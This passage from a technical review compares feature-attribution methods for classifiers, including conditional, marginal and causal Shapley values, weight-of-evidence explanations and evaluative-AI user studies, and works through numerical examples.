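These estimates normally come without any measure of uncertainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides confidence intervals for a related quantity, which measures how much each feature reduces the average squared difference between the model's output and v(S) over a whole dataset. The method corrects for the extra error from estimating v(S) with a limited number of random draws.

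In simulations with 500 cases and five independent features, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage fell to 73% and 68% for those two, and larger samples did not help. Fitting a Gaussian copula to data with a different kind of dependence also reduced coverage, to 80% and 88% for the features affected. The intervals are therefore least reliable for strongly correlated features, which is where conditional and marginal removal differ most. Gnasso suggests treating such features as a group.

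A significant conditional value doesn't show that the model uses a feature. In one simulation, the model was f = 2x₁ + x₃, and the unused feature x₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. All features had a variance of 1, so the term 2x₁ contributes 4 to the variance of the output. x₂ alone explains 0.8² = 64% of this, or 2.56. With conditional removal, the Shapley formula gives x₂ half of that, 1.28, and leaves 2.72 for x₁. Marginal removal gives x₂ 0 and x₁ 4. The conditional method found x₂ significant in all 60 repetitions, while the marginal method did so in 5% of them. In two real datasets, on concrete and Californian housing, all eight features were significant. Gnasso nevertheless describes the results as statements of "model-internal feature use".

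### Correlation and cause

The main philosophical objection to conditional removal is that it mistakes correlation for causation. For a linear model of two features with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ, Rozenfeld gives the conditional attribution

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

and the same formula for φ₂ with the features exchanged. (It assumes that the average of each feature is proportional to the value of the other, as it is for normal distributions.) If the model ignores x₁, so that β₁ = 0, the attribution is still (ρ/2)β₂x₁. Rozenfeld interprets this as the effect of an imaginary causal arrow from x₁ to x₂.

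Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, call a similar problem causal reversal. If x₁ influences x₂, learning x₂ changes what we expect x₁ to be, so x₂ gets credit for x₁'s contribution.

Reasoning from effects to causes is legitimate when the question is what a feature reveals. Fever doesn't cause flu, but a doctor who observes a fever is right to consider flu more likely. The classifier's posterior works the same way, since in the two-feature example the class influences x₁ and not the other way round. Rejecting conditional values because they run against the direction of causation would therefore mean rejecting the posterior too.

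The objection is stronger when supporters of conditional values use them to give advice. Michiels and colleagues recommend them for an obese hospital patient who might lower the predicted risk by losing weight. But obesity would get the same share if a high heart rate caused obesity, or if a third condition caused both, and then losing weight would not change the prediction. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relationships are more intuitive than statistical ones, but use conditional values because the causal relationships are often unknown. That is a good reason to report what obesity reveals about the prediction, but it does not justify advising the patient.

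They also propose dividing each conditional value into two parts. The first is the change in output from setting a newly known feature while the missing features keep their previous distribution. The second is the change from then updating that distribution. In the two-feature example, the 1.54 for x₁ splits into 1.75 and −0.21, and the −0.54 for x₂ splits into −1.29 and 0.75. The second part for x₂ is positive because a high x₂ suggests a high x₁. The split shows how much of a value comes from correlations, but not whether those correlations are causal. The first parts differ from the marginal values of 2.5 and −1.5 because they take account of the features already known.

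### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, offer a third value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues used the same notation in their defence of marginal removal, but they meant overwriting the program's inputs. Heskes and colleagues mean changing the known features in the real world, which also changes the missing features they influence but not the missing features that cause them.

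They compare the value functions for a model f = βx₂ that ignores x₁. Here are the attributions for β = 1 and the input (1, 1), if the average of x₂ is 0.6 among cases with x₁ = 1:

| Relationship in the world | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| x₂ influences x₁ | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
| Something else influences both | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) |
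| Each influences the other | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.3, 0.7) |

Only the causal values depend on the relationship. In one of their illustrations, x₁ is the season, x₂ is the temperature and the output is the predicted number of bicycle rentals. An autumn day and a winter day, both at 13 degrees, get the same marginal explanation, although 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Causal values give the season credit for its influence on the temperature.

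How much credit it should get is debatable. The causal values above average over both orders in which the features can become known. *Asymmetric* Shapley values use only orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give (0.6, 0.4) in the first row. Heskes and colleagues note that people often blame the root cause of a chain of events, which favours the asymmetric version. But an arrow that represents no effect can change the asymmetric values a lot. For a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, the attributions are normally ¼ each when the output is 1. Adding an arrow from x₁ to x₂ changes them to 0 and ½.

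In the two-feature example, both sensors pick up the same background noise and neither influences the other, so the causal values of the log-odds are the marginal ones, (2.5, −1.5). If x₂ instead measured the noise source itself, setting x₂ to 1 would also raise x₁ by 0.6 on average, and the causal values would be (1.75, −0.75), even though the data and the classifier could be identical.

Causal Shapley values explain the model's output f(X), whereas a related method, do-Shapley, replaces f(X) with the actual outcome Y. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms, but *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that the methods can behave very differently when the outcome causes the features. In the two-feature example, changing a sensor reading would not change the class, so both do-Shapley values would be zero, while the causal Shapley value of x₂ remains −1.5. *cc-Shapley*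 treats a negative value for such a feature as false. The value would be false as a claim about how x₂ affects the class, but it correctly describes how the classifier's output responds to x₂.

All these methods need a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from data with the PC algorithm, which tests whether features remain dependent once others are known. The algorithm cannot always determine which way an arrow points. The four relationships in the table can produce the same distribution of x₁ and x₂, so we could not work out which row applies from any amount of data on these two features alone. Heskes and colleagues need only partial knowledge of the causal order, though someone must still provide that knowledge.

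Methods that use the same causal graph can still give different attributions. Sun and colleagues criticise the symmetric causal values because they set an effect to its observed value while its cause is still unknown. They criticise the asymmetric values because these omit the credit a cause could receive in combination with its effects. Their method attributes the output to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies four requirements together, but two of these requirements correspond directly to their criticisms of the earlier methods.

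## Weight of evidence: attributing the class likelihood

Unlike LIME and SHAP, explanations based on the weight of evidence take the class likelihood as their target. The statistician I. J. Good, who popularised the idea in publications from 1950 to 1985, traced it back at least to an 1878 article by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon also used it, according to *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to complex classifiers. The same four researchers and Harmanpreet Kaur extended the method in the 2021 paper that compares it with LIME and SHAP. Explanations of this kind already existed for simple classifiers. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) mentions ExplainD, a 2006 system that used naive Bayes to display the evidence for and against a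 decision.

### Two definitions and three axioms

Let h be a hypothesis, such as "this patient has flu", and e some evidence, such as a fever. The odds of h are O(h) = P(h) / P(not h). The weight of evidence has two equivalent definitions:

woe(h : e) = log [O(h | e) / O(h)]

woe(h : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The weight of evidence can be written in two ways, which are equal by Bayes' rule. One compares the odds of the hypothesis before and after seeing the evidence, and the other compares the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false.

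Good showed that, up to a constant factor, this is the only measure that satisfies three axioms:

1. The weight depends only on P(e | h) and P(e | not h).
2. The posterior P(h | e) depends only on the prior P(h) and the weight.
3. Weights add up: woe(h : e₁ and e₂) = woe(h : e₁) + woe(h : e₂ | e₁).

The last term is the weight of e₂ among cases where e₁ holds. The axioms lead to a logarithm because evidence affects the posterior only through the ratio of the two likelihoods. These ratios multiply as evidence comes in, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The constant factor corresponds to the choice of base for the logarithm.

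The appendix of the 2021 paper by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues omits the condition on e₁ from the third axiom and adds the two separate weights. This is correct if the two pieces of evidence are independent within each class, but not in general.

### Dividing the evidence among features

Applying the third axiom repeatedly gives a chain rule for any number of features:

woe(h : x) = log [P(x₁ | h) / P(x₁ | not h)] + log [P(x₂ | x₁, h) / P(x₂ | x₁, not h)] + …

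Each feature's term is conditional on the features before it. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), the total weight of evidence for class 1 is 1.0. Taken separately, x₁ has a weight of 1.6, because its class means are 1.6 apart and its variance is 1, and x₂ has a weight of 0, because it has the same distribution in both classes. These separate weights add up to 1.6, which is more than the total of 1.0.

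The chain rule corrects this. Among cases with x₁ = 1, x₂ averages 0.12 in class 1 and 1.08 in class 0, with a variance of 0.64 in both. The value x₂ = 1 is much closer to the class-0 average, so its conditional weight is (0.08² − 0.88²) / (2 · 0.64) = −0.6. If x₂ comes first, its weight is 0 and x₁ gets the whole 1.0.

| Division at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature on its own | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
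| x₁ first, then x₂ | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Good's axioms therefore determine the weight of any set of features but not each feature's share. The last row gives the Shapley values for a value function that returns the weight of evidence of the known features. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead use a single order of the features. They recommend basing it on known independence relations between the features or, if none are known, choosing it at random or sorting the features by their evidence.

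Sorting the features can make the explanation unstable. Suppose the feature that most favours the predicted class comes first, as in the 2019 algorithm. At (0.1, 1), the classifier predicts class 0, with log-odds of 1.25 in its favour. On its own, x₁ counts slightly against class 0, so x₂ comes first and gets 0, and x₁ gets 1.25. At (−0.1, 1), x₁ on its own counts slightly in favour of class 0, so it comes first and gets 0.16, and x₂ gets 1.59. Changing one sensor reading by 0.2 moves nearly all of the evidence from x₁ to x₂.

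The conditional terms are often hard to calculate, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also allow a shortcut that treats the features as independent within each class, as naive Bayes does. The order then doesn't matter. But in the example, the shortcut gives 1.6 and 0, the same overconfident result as naive Bayes, because it leaves out the correction for noise.

### The algorithm

With many classes, a single comparison between the predicted class and all others is hard to interpret. A doctor would learn little from the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore rule out the alternatives in steps:

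1. Start with all the classes, and choose a subset that contains the predicted class.
2. Show the prior log-odds of this subset against the remaining classes.
3. Go through the features, or groups of related features, in some order. For each one, compute its weight of evidence for the subset, given the features before it.
4. Show these weights and their total.
5. Discard the classes outside the subset, and repeat until only the predicted class remains.

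An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first compare viral with bacterial diseases, then flu with other viral diseases. If the classes have no natural grouping, the algorithm looks for a subset with strong evidence in its favour and penalises subsets much larger or smaller than half of the remaining classes. This keeps the explanation to about ten steps for a thousand classes.

One example in the 2019 paper explains a naive Bayes classifier of breast tumours, whose 30 input measurements are divided into ten groups. For one tumour, the prior log-odds, the radius and the area counted slightly against malignancy. The classifier still predicted malignancy because the concavity and compactness of the cells counted very strongly in favour of it.

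Showing the prior separately is meant to prevent the base rate fallacy, the common mistake of ignoring how frequent a condition is when judging a symptom. The separation is complete with two classes, but with more, the weights still depend on some of the priors, because the likelihood for a group of classes is an average weighted by their priors. Suppose 80% of patients with flu or pneumonia have a fever, but only 20% of those with a cold. If 90% of the patients without flu have a cold and the rest have pneumonia, 26% of them have a fever, and the weight of a fever for flu is log(0.80/0.26) = 1.12. If colds and pneumonia are equally common, the weight falls to log(0.80/0.50) = 0.47, even though the symptoms of each disease are the same.

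### Estimating class likelihoods for a black box

A naive Bayes classifier computes class likelihoods itself, but most classifiers don't. For these, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose fitting a separate density model, which estimates how the inputs are distributed within each class. They fit it to the classifier's predicted classes instead of the true ones, so that it describes the classifier and not the data. The density model has to be fitted only once, whereas LIME fits a new model for every prediction.

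In 2019, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues did this for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They divided each image into blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and trained a neural density model on the blocks in random orders, to reduce the influence of any one order. In one image, the strongest evidence for "4 or 9" against "3 or 7" came from areas that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7.

Using predicted classes as labels discards the classifier's confidence. The predicted class is a fixed function of the input, so each input can occur in only one class. In the two-feature example, the classifier predicts class 1 whenever 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ is positive. The input (1, 1) therefore never occurs among cases labelled 0, so its likelihood there is zero and the exact weight of evidence is infinite. The weight of evidence is also infinite at (3, 1), although the classifier's probability of class 1 is 0.73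 at (1, 1) and 0.998 at (3, 1).

The chain rule gives the infinite weight to whichever feature comes last. If x₁ comes first, its weight is 2.73 and the weight of x₂ is infinite. If x₂ comes first, its weight is 0 and the weight of x₁ is infinite.

In practice, density models return finite values because they smooth over the sharp boundary between the two groups of inputs, so the result depends on how they smooth. The table shows the total weight at (1, 1) that different density models would reach with unlimited data.

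| Labels | Exact densities | Normal densities with correlation | Normal densities without correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class | Infinite | 1.83 | 2.43 |
| Drawn from the posterior | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The second row avoids the problem by drawing each label at random from the classifier's probabilities, so that (1, 1) gets label 1 in 73% of draws. The exact weight is then the classifier's log-odds minus the log-odds of its average probability. It is finite unless the classifier returns a probability of exactly 0 or 1, as some random forests do. Including every case in both classes, weighted by its two class probabilities, would also work and would remove the randomness.

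Even with random labels, a feature the classifier ignores can get evidence. Under the naive Bayes classifier in the example, the unused x₂ can get credit because it is correlated with x₁, as with conditional removal. Its weight of evidence is about 0.6 if it comes first and 0 if x₁ comes first.

### Accuracy and robustness

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well the weights can be estimated from a limited number of cases. They trained a naive Bayes classifier with normal distributions on 1,000 artificial cases, so they knew the true weights. They treated this classifier as a black box and fitted a second naive Bayes model to its outputs on separate cases. They compared the estimated and true weights for ten test inputs, measuring the squared error and how closely the feature rankings matched. Accuracy improved with more cases and fell gradually with more features.

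The test favoured the method because the classifier and the density model made the same independence assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Even with this shared assumption, fitting the density model to predicted labels can cause an error that more data will not remove. In the two-feature example, the true weight of x₁ = 1 for the naive Bayes classifier is 1.6. If a naive Bayes model with normal distributions were fitted to the predicted classes, its estimate of this weight would converge to 3.7. The error is small only if the classes barely overlap, because the predicted and true classes are then nearly identical.

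A second experiment compared the robustness of weight of evidence, LIME and SHAP for naive Bayes classifiers on standard datasets. It measured the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of the input. The researchers considered ratios far from 1 undesirable, because they mean the explanation is either too sensitive or not responsive enough. On all but one dataset, weight of evidence was on average at least as close to 1 as the other two methods.

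This comparison depends on the units, so closeness to 1 is not a fair way to rank the methods. For the naive Bayes classifier in the example, the weight of x₁ is 1.6·x₁, so the measure is 1.6 everywhere. With base-10 logarithms it would be 0.69, although the explanation would contain the same information.

Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply weight of evidence to LIME and SHAP themselves. The hypothesis is that certain features are relevant to a prediction, and the evidence is the results of running the explanation method many times on the same input. The posterior is the share of runs that select exactly these features, and the prior is 1/2^k for k features. If 95 of 100 runs select the same two features, the weight of evidence is log(0.95/0.05) − log(0.25/0.75) = 4.0, and it is infinite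 if all 100 do.

When the hypothesis comes from the explanation method's own average attribution, the result measures only stability. A method that returned the same wrong features every time would get an infinite weight. Conti and colleagues state a theorem that the weight grows without limit as the variance of the attributions goes to zero. One version assumes that the attributions are independent and always sum to 1, which is possible only if they don't vary at all. The conclusion is still plausible, since less variable attributions normally select the same features more often. The hypothesis can also come from an expert's choice of relevant features, which makes the test of LIME or SHAP more informative if the expert is right about the classifier.

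### Interviews with practitioners

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning practitioners as they used a weight-of-evidence tool to explain a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. For one article, the tool added evidence of 5.69 to prior log-odds of −1.09 for world news, giving posterior log-odds of 4.60 and a probability of 0.99. Sessions began with a 40-minute tutorial and lasted 1.7 hours on average.

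Participants spent a third of their tutorial time on the section about prior probabilities, but seven of the ten still struggled with them. Most ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still correctly answered later questions where priors were relevant, perhaps because the tool also displayed the resulting probabilities. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values.

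The step-by-step explanations were more successful. Seven participants used them to explain correctly why the classifier had rejected certain categories, and one described them as a story of how the prediction came about. Participants also liked switching between individual features and groups of features. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that weight of evidence is easier to understand than LIME or SHAP. The tutorial may have added to the confusion because it gave log 2 as 0.30, the base-10 value, but used natural logarithms in its scale for the strength of evidence.

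The explanations may also have revealed little about the random forest. The study's notebook passed the forest and its training articles to a naive Bayes density model. The forest classified all of those articles correctly, so its predicted labels matched the true ones. If the density model learned from these labels, its weights would have been the same for any other classifier that fitted the training data perfectly. The total for the world-news article matches the forest's probability, possibly because the notebook switched on a correction to the total, but the density model determined how the total was divided among the features.

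### Decisions with evidence instead of recommendations

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed *evaluative AI*, a form of decision support that presents evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. He argued that recommendations make people fixate on one answer, which they then accept or reject too readily. Weight of evidence suits this approach because it gives evidence for and against every class.

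Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction and was not told which price the evidence was about. A third group saw the evidence for all three prices but no prediction. The model was naive Bayes, so the weights were exact for that model and did not depend on the order of the features.

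Participants assigned a probability to each price and were graded with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Result | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
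| Different answer when the model was right | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |

Participants who saw evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than those in either other group, and every group took about 18 minutes. This is encouraging, but the group that did best also saw the most information. A further group given both the prediction and the evidence for all three prices would have shown whether hiding the prediction helped.

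The model was also wrong about half of the houses by design, which favors people who disagree with it. Those who saw all the evidence agreed with a wrong model 20.6 percentage points less often than the first group, but they also disagreed with a correct one 6.6 points more often. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, and everyone who disagreed with a wrong prediction found the right answer, the first group would give more correct answers once the model was right more than about 76% of the time.

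Le and colleagues asked another 95 people to explain their answers in writing. Those who saw evidence for all three prices referred to it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed that the model was uncertain when two prices had similar evidence. But the evidence could also mislead them. For one expensive house, every feature favoured a medium price, and everyone in this group chose that price.

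Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no significant benefit from evaluative AI. The experiment asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics. Participants in the evaluative AI group could click to see evidence for and against.

| Support | Average Brier score |
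|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| None | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

The differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The experiment is not a replication of the house-price study, because its "evidence" consisted of SHAP values from a logistic regression. In the two-feature example, the marginal SHAP value of x₂ would count as evidence of −1.5 against class 1, whereas the weight of evidence of x₂ on its own is 0. There were also only two possible answers, so participants had no range of hypotheses to compare. Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened all the evidence in every round. The model's own score of 0.178 was not much better than that of people without help, so there was little room for any support to improve their estimates. The result therefore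 doesn't refute the earlier one, but it suggests that making evidence available is not enough.

Both experiments used people without specialist training, whereas Miller intended the approach for important decisions by experts. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise describes it as best suited to fields such as medicine and law, where decision makers have time to explore the options. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a skin cancer tool that finds visual concepts such as irregular pigmentation in a photograph and gives their weight of evidence for each of seven diagnoses. With eight concepts, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 80.6, compared with 80.3 for the original neural network. But the tool replaces the network's final layer with a weight-of-evidence model, so it explains the new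 classifier, not the original. The researchers left evaluation by medical experts to future work.

Experts may also want to change the evidence. Le and colleagues suggest multiplying each weight by an importance factor, so that a doctor could set the weight of irrelevant body hair in a skin photograph to zero. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), a position paper, proposes letting users dispute a weight or add their own evidence and hypotheses. Such changes could correct an error that the user recognises, but the adjusted total would no longer explain the classifier's prediction.

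## How far the comparison with generative and discriminative models holds

A generative model contains more information than a discriminative one. The class likelihoods and the prior determine the posterior, but many different class likelihoods lead to the same posterior. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest that weight of evidence relates to LIME and SHAP as generative models relate to discriminative ones. If so, weight of evidence should need information that LIME and SHAP don't, and it should agree with them only where that information makes no difference.

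### Classifiers for which the explanations agree

For naive Bayes, the log-odds are the prior log-odds plus the evidence of each feature. Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023), in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier*, worked out the Shapley values of this sum:

φᵢ = log [P(xᵢ | y=1) / P(xᵢ | y=0)] − average of the same log ratio over all cases

The SHAP value is therefore the evidence minus a constant that depends on the feature and the population but not on the case. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, point out that subtracting a constant leaves distances unchanged. Two cases are as far apart in their SHAP values as in their evidence, so either set of values can be used to group cases that the classifier treats alike.

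Suppose two sensors have readings that are independent within each class, with variance 1 and means of (1.25, −0.75) in class 1 and (−1.25, 0.75) in class 0. The classes are equally likely. The evidence is then 2.5·x₁ from the first sensor and −1.5·x₂ from the second. Both average zero, so the SHAP values at (1, 1) equal the evidence, (2.5, −1.5).

This holds only for marginal removal. Lemaire and colleagues define their value function by conditional removal, but their calculation draws the missing features from the overall distribution. The two kinds of removal differ even for naive Bayes, because features that are independent within each class are usually dependent overall. In this example, a high x₁ suggests class 1 and therefore a low x₂. Conditional removal gives (3.97, −2.97).

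With more than two classes, Lemaire and Clérot compare each class with all the others together, and the equality still holds if every class keeps a separate number. They have to assume that the features are also independent within the merged group, which naive Bayes does not imply. Suppose fever and cough each occur in half of flu patients. The other patients are split evenly between a disease in which each symptom has a probability of 90% and one in which it has a probability of 10%. Each symptom alone is then no evidence for or against flu. But 41% of the other patients have both symptoms, compared with 25% of flu patients, so the two together have a weight of log(0.25/0.41) = −0.49.

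For logistic regression, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues equate a feature's evidence with its coefficient times its value, βᵢxᵢ. This is correct if the features are independent within each class and the intercept equals the prior log-odds. Recalibrating the first sensor so that its class means are 2.5 and 0 is enough to break the condition on the intercept. The sensor's evidence becomes 2.5x₁ − 3.125, but its fitted coefficient is still 2.5, so β₁x₁ omits the −3.125. That term is now part of the intercept, where it can't be traced to a particular feature.

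They also state, without giving the proof, that LIME recovers the coefficients of a logistic regression if it has unlimited samples, no penalty and a logistic link, which fits a logistic curve to the probability instead of a straight line. This is because the classifier is then one of the candidate surrogates, and it fits its own outputs perfectly whatever the weights on the artificial cases. The standard tabular software uses bins and a straight line, so it doesn't have this property.

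### One posterior, many class likelihoods

For the two independent sensors, the log-odds are 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂, the same function f as in the original two-feature example, where x₁ and x₂ share background noise and x₂ has the same distribution in both classes. No test of the classifier's outputs could distinguish the two situations, but some explanations differ between them.

| Explanation of the log-odds at (1, 1) | Sensors with shared noise | Independent sensors |
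|---|---|---|
| Coefficient times value | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| SHAP, marginal removal | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| SHAP, conditional removal | (1.54, −0.54) | (3.97, −2.97) |
| Evidence of each feature on its own | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| Evidence averaged over both orders | (1.3, −0.3) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that one can't read the likelihood of a single feature off the posterior without a further assumption. They describe this assumption as the absence of interactions between features, and elsewhere as conditional independence. Only conditional independence is enough. The function f has no interaction term in either column, but its coefficients in the left column still differ from the evidence.

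The missing information is the overall distribution of the inputs, since

P(x | y) = P(y | x) · P(x) / P(y)

and P(y) is just the average of the posterior over P(x). Anyone who has the classifier and a good model of P(x) can calculate the class likelihoods that the two imply. Conditional removal needs the same two ingredients. Marginal SHAP needs much less (for a linear function, only the means), and the coefficients need nothing beyond f.

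The comparison is right that evidence requires something the posterior lacks, but it divides the methods incorrectly. Marginal SHAP and LIME with a logistic link belong in one group, and conditional SHAP belongs in the other with the weight of evidence. Since Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal, the comparison fits SHAP as the usual software computes it better than SHAP as originally defined.

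### The effect of the prior

Another supposed advantage of evidence is that it leaves out the base rate. If P(y=1) in the original example falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while the distribution of the readings within each class stays the same, the log-odds become 2.5·x₁ − 1.5·x₂ − 1.39.

| At the input (1, 1) | P(y=1) = 0.5 | P(y=1) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of evidence | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Posterior for class 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
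| Average log-odds over all cases | 0 | −2.59 |
| SHAP, marginal removal | (2.5, −1.5) | (3.7, −1.5) |
| SHAP, conditional removal | (1.54, −0.54) | (2.54, −0.34) |
| Evidence averaged over both orders | (1.3, −0.3) | (1.3, −0.3) |

The SHAP value of x₁ rises even though the posterior falls. The average reading of x₁ is now 0.2 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.8 = −0.48, so a reading of 1 is further above average than before, and its SHAP value is 2.5 · (1 + 0.48) = 3.7. The SHAP values explain why this case has higher log-odds than a typical case, which now belongs to class 0.

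The two kinds of explanation can have opposite signs. Suppose class 1 is rarer and the naive Bayes classifier for these sensors, which uses only x₁, receives a reading of −0.2. The evidence is 1.6 · (−0.2) = −0.32, slightly against class 1, because the reading is closer to the class-0 mean. The SHAP value is 1.6 · (−0.2 + 0.48) = +0.45, because the reading is higher than average. A doctor who reads the SHAP value as evidence would wrongly take this reading as a sign of the disease, although it is weak evidence against it.

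The prior affects marginal SHAP values only through the background cases, since changing the intercept of a linear function leaves the values unchanged. If we use a background set with equal numbers from both classes, the values return to (2.5, −1.5), which add up to the total evidence of 1.0, and the starting value is −1.39, the prior log-odds. The log-odds for the case are then split into the prior and the contribution from the features, as in a weight-of-evidence explanation. This split is exact for normal classes with a common covariance matrix but may be only approximate for others. The balanced background set also means that the case is compared with an even mixture of the classes instead of a typical case, which a user may not want.

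### Averaging before or after the logarithm

SHAP can also produce the evidence itself. Applied to the features in a set S, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of P(y=1 | x_S) = prior log-odds + weight of evidence of x_S

If we take the left side as the value function, the prior cancels from every difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), leaving the evidence from feature i given the features already known. The Shapley formula averages this evidence over all feature orders, so the original example gives the same shares of 1.3 and −0.3 that we found with the chain rule.

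These numbers can be computed without modelling a class likelihood, by averaging the classifier's probability over the removed features, conditional on the ones kept, and then taking the log-odds of the average. Conditional SHAP for log-odds takes the log-odds first and then averages, which is why its shares are (1.54, −0.54).

For an ideal classifier, the only difference between a posterior explanation and a likelihood explanation can thus be whether one averages before or after taking the logarithm. The identity still holds for an imperfect classifier, but the evidence concerns labels drawn from the classifier's own probabilities, not the true classes.

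Lemaire and colleagues noticed something similar in naive Bayes, where they say the two measures take the average at different points in the calculation. They also repeat a claim that averaging a naive Bayes posterior over draws from a feature's overall distribution removes that feature exactly. The derivation replaces the probability of the whole input with a product of separate probabilities, so it requires features that are independent overall. For the independent sensors at (1, 1), averaging over such draws for x₂ gives a posterior of 0.83, but the posterior from x₁ alone is 0.92. The resulting weight for x₂ is −0.61 instead of −1.5.

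### Prediction difference analysis

An older method already combined posteriors with evidence. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining a prediction by removing one feature at a time and measuring the change. According to Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, they considered three ways of removing a feature: marking it as unknown, which few classifiers allow, retraining without it, and averaging the classifier's probability over its possible values. One of their measures of the change was

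log-odds of P(y | x) − log-odds of P(y | x without feature i)

which they called the weight of evidence. The name is accurate if the removal is. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals

log [P(xᵢ | other features, y=1) / P(xᵢ | other features, y=0)]

which is the evidence of feature i when it comes last in the chain rule. In practice, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko drew the replacement values from the feature's overall distribution, and the equality then fails. Zintgraf and colleagues drew them from an estimate of the distribution given the surrounding features.

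| Prediction difference at (1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall draws, as in 2008 | 1.64 | −0.84 | 0.80 |
| Exact conditional draws | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The lower row contains the evidence of x₁ given x₂ and of x₂ given x₁. (The 2017 paper uses base-2 logarithms, which would turn these into 1.44 and −0.87.) The two values in the row don't add up to 1.0, because each treats its feature as the last one added, and both features can't be last in the same order. The method can also miss evidence entirely. If two sensors always give identical readings, each reading can be reconstructed from the other, so both sensors get zero, however informative they are. The Shapley version would give each sensor half of their joint evidence.

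Zintgraf and colleagues applied the method to three networks that classify photographs. They removed 10 × 10 pixel patches and drew replacements from a normal distribution conditioned on the surrounding 14 × 14 patch. These conditional draws produced maps more concentrated on the object, while draws from the overall distribution also highlighted areas that were easy to predict from their neighbours, such as parts of a saxophone. This is expected from the formula, since a predictable patch adds little evidence to the rest of the picture. But the evidence for this improvement is a set of example images, and a map that looks better to a person isn't necessarily a better account of the network. The calculation took 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

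One map shows that these numbers are contrastive. For a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face counted for the label and parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the network took the white body as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf". An explanation computed entirely from posteriors can therefore compare hypotheses in the way that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues want weight of evidence to.

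### Generative models as explanation tools

The distribution that Zintgraf and colleagues sample from is a small generative model. Later methods use larger ones, for example to fill in a removed part of an image with plausible content (inpainting) before running the classifier again. A method can contain a generative model and still explain the posterior rather than the class likelihood. If it reports how much the probability of "dog" falls when generated background replaces the ears, it measures a change in the posterior and uses the generative model only to produce inputs for the classifier.

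O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, make this separation explicit. They train a generative model that builds inputs from a few independent hidden factors, divided into a group α that should influence the classifier and a group β that should not. Training maximises

(influence of α on the classifier's output) + λ · (similarity between generated and real inputs)

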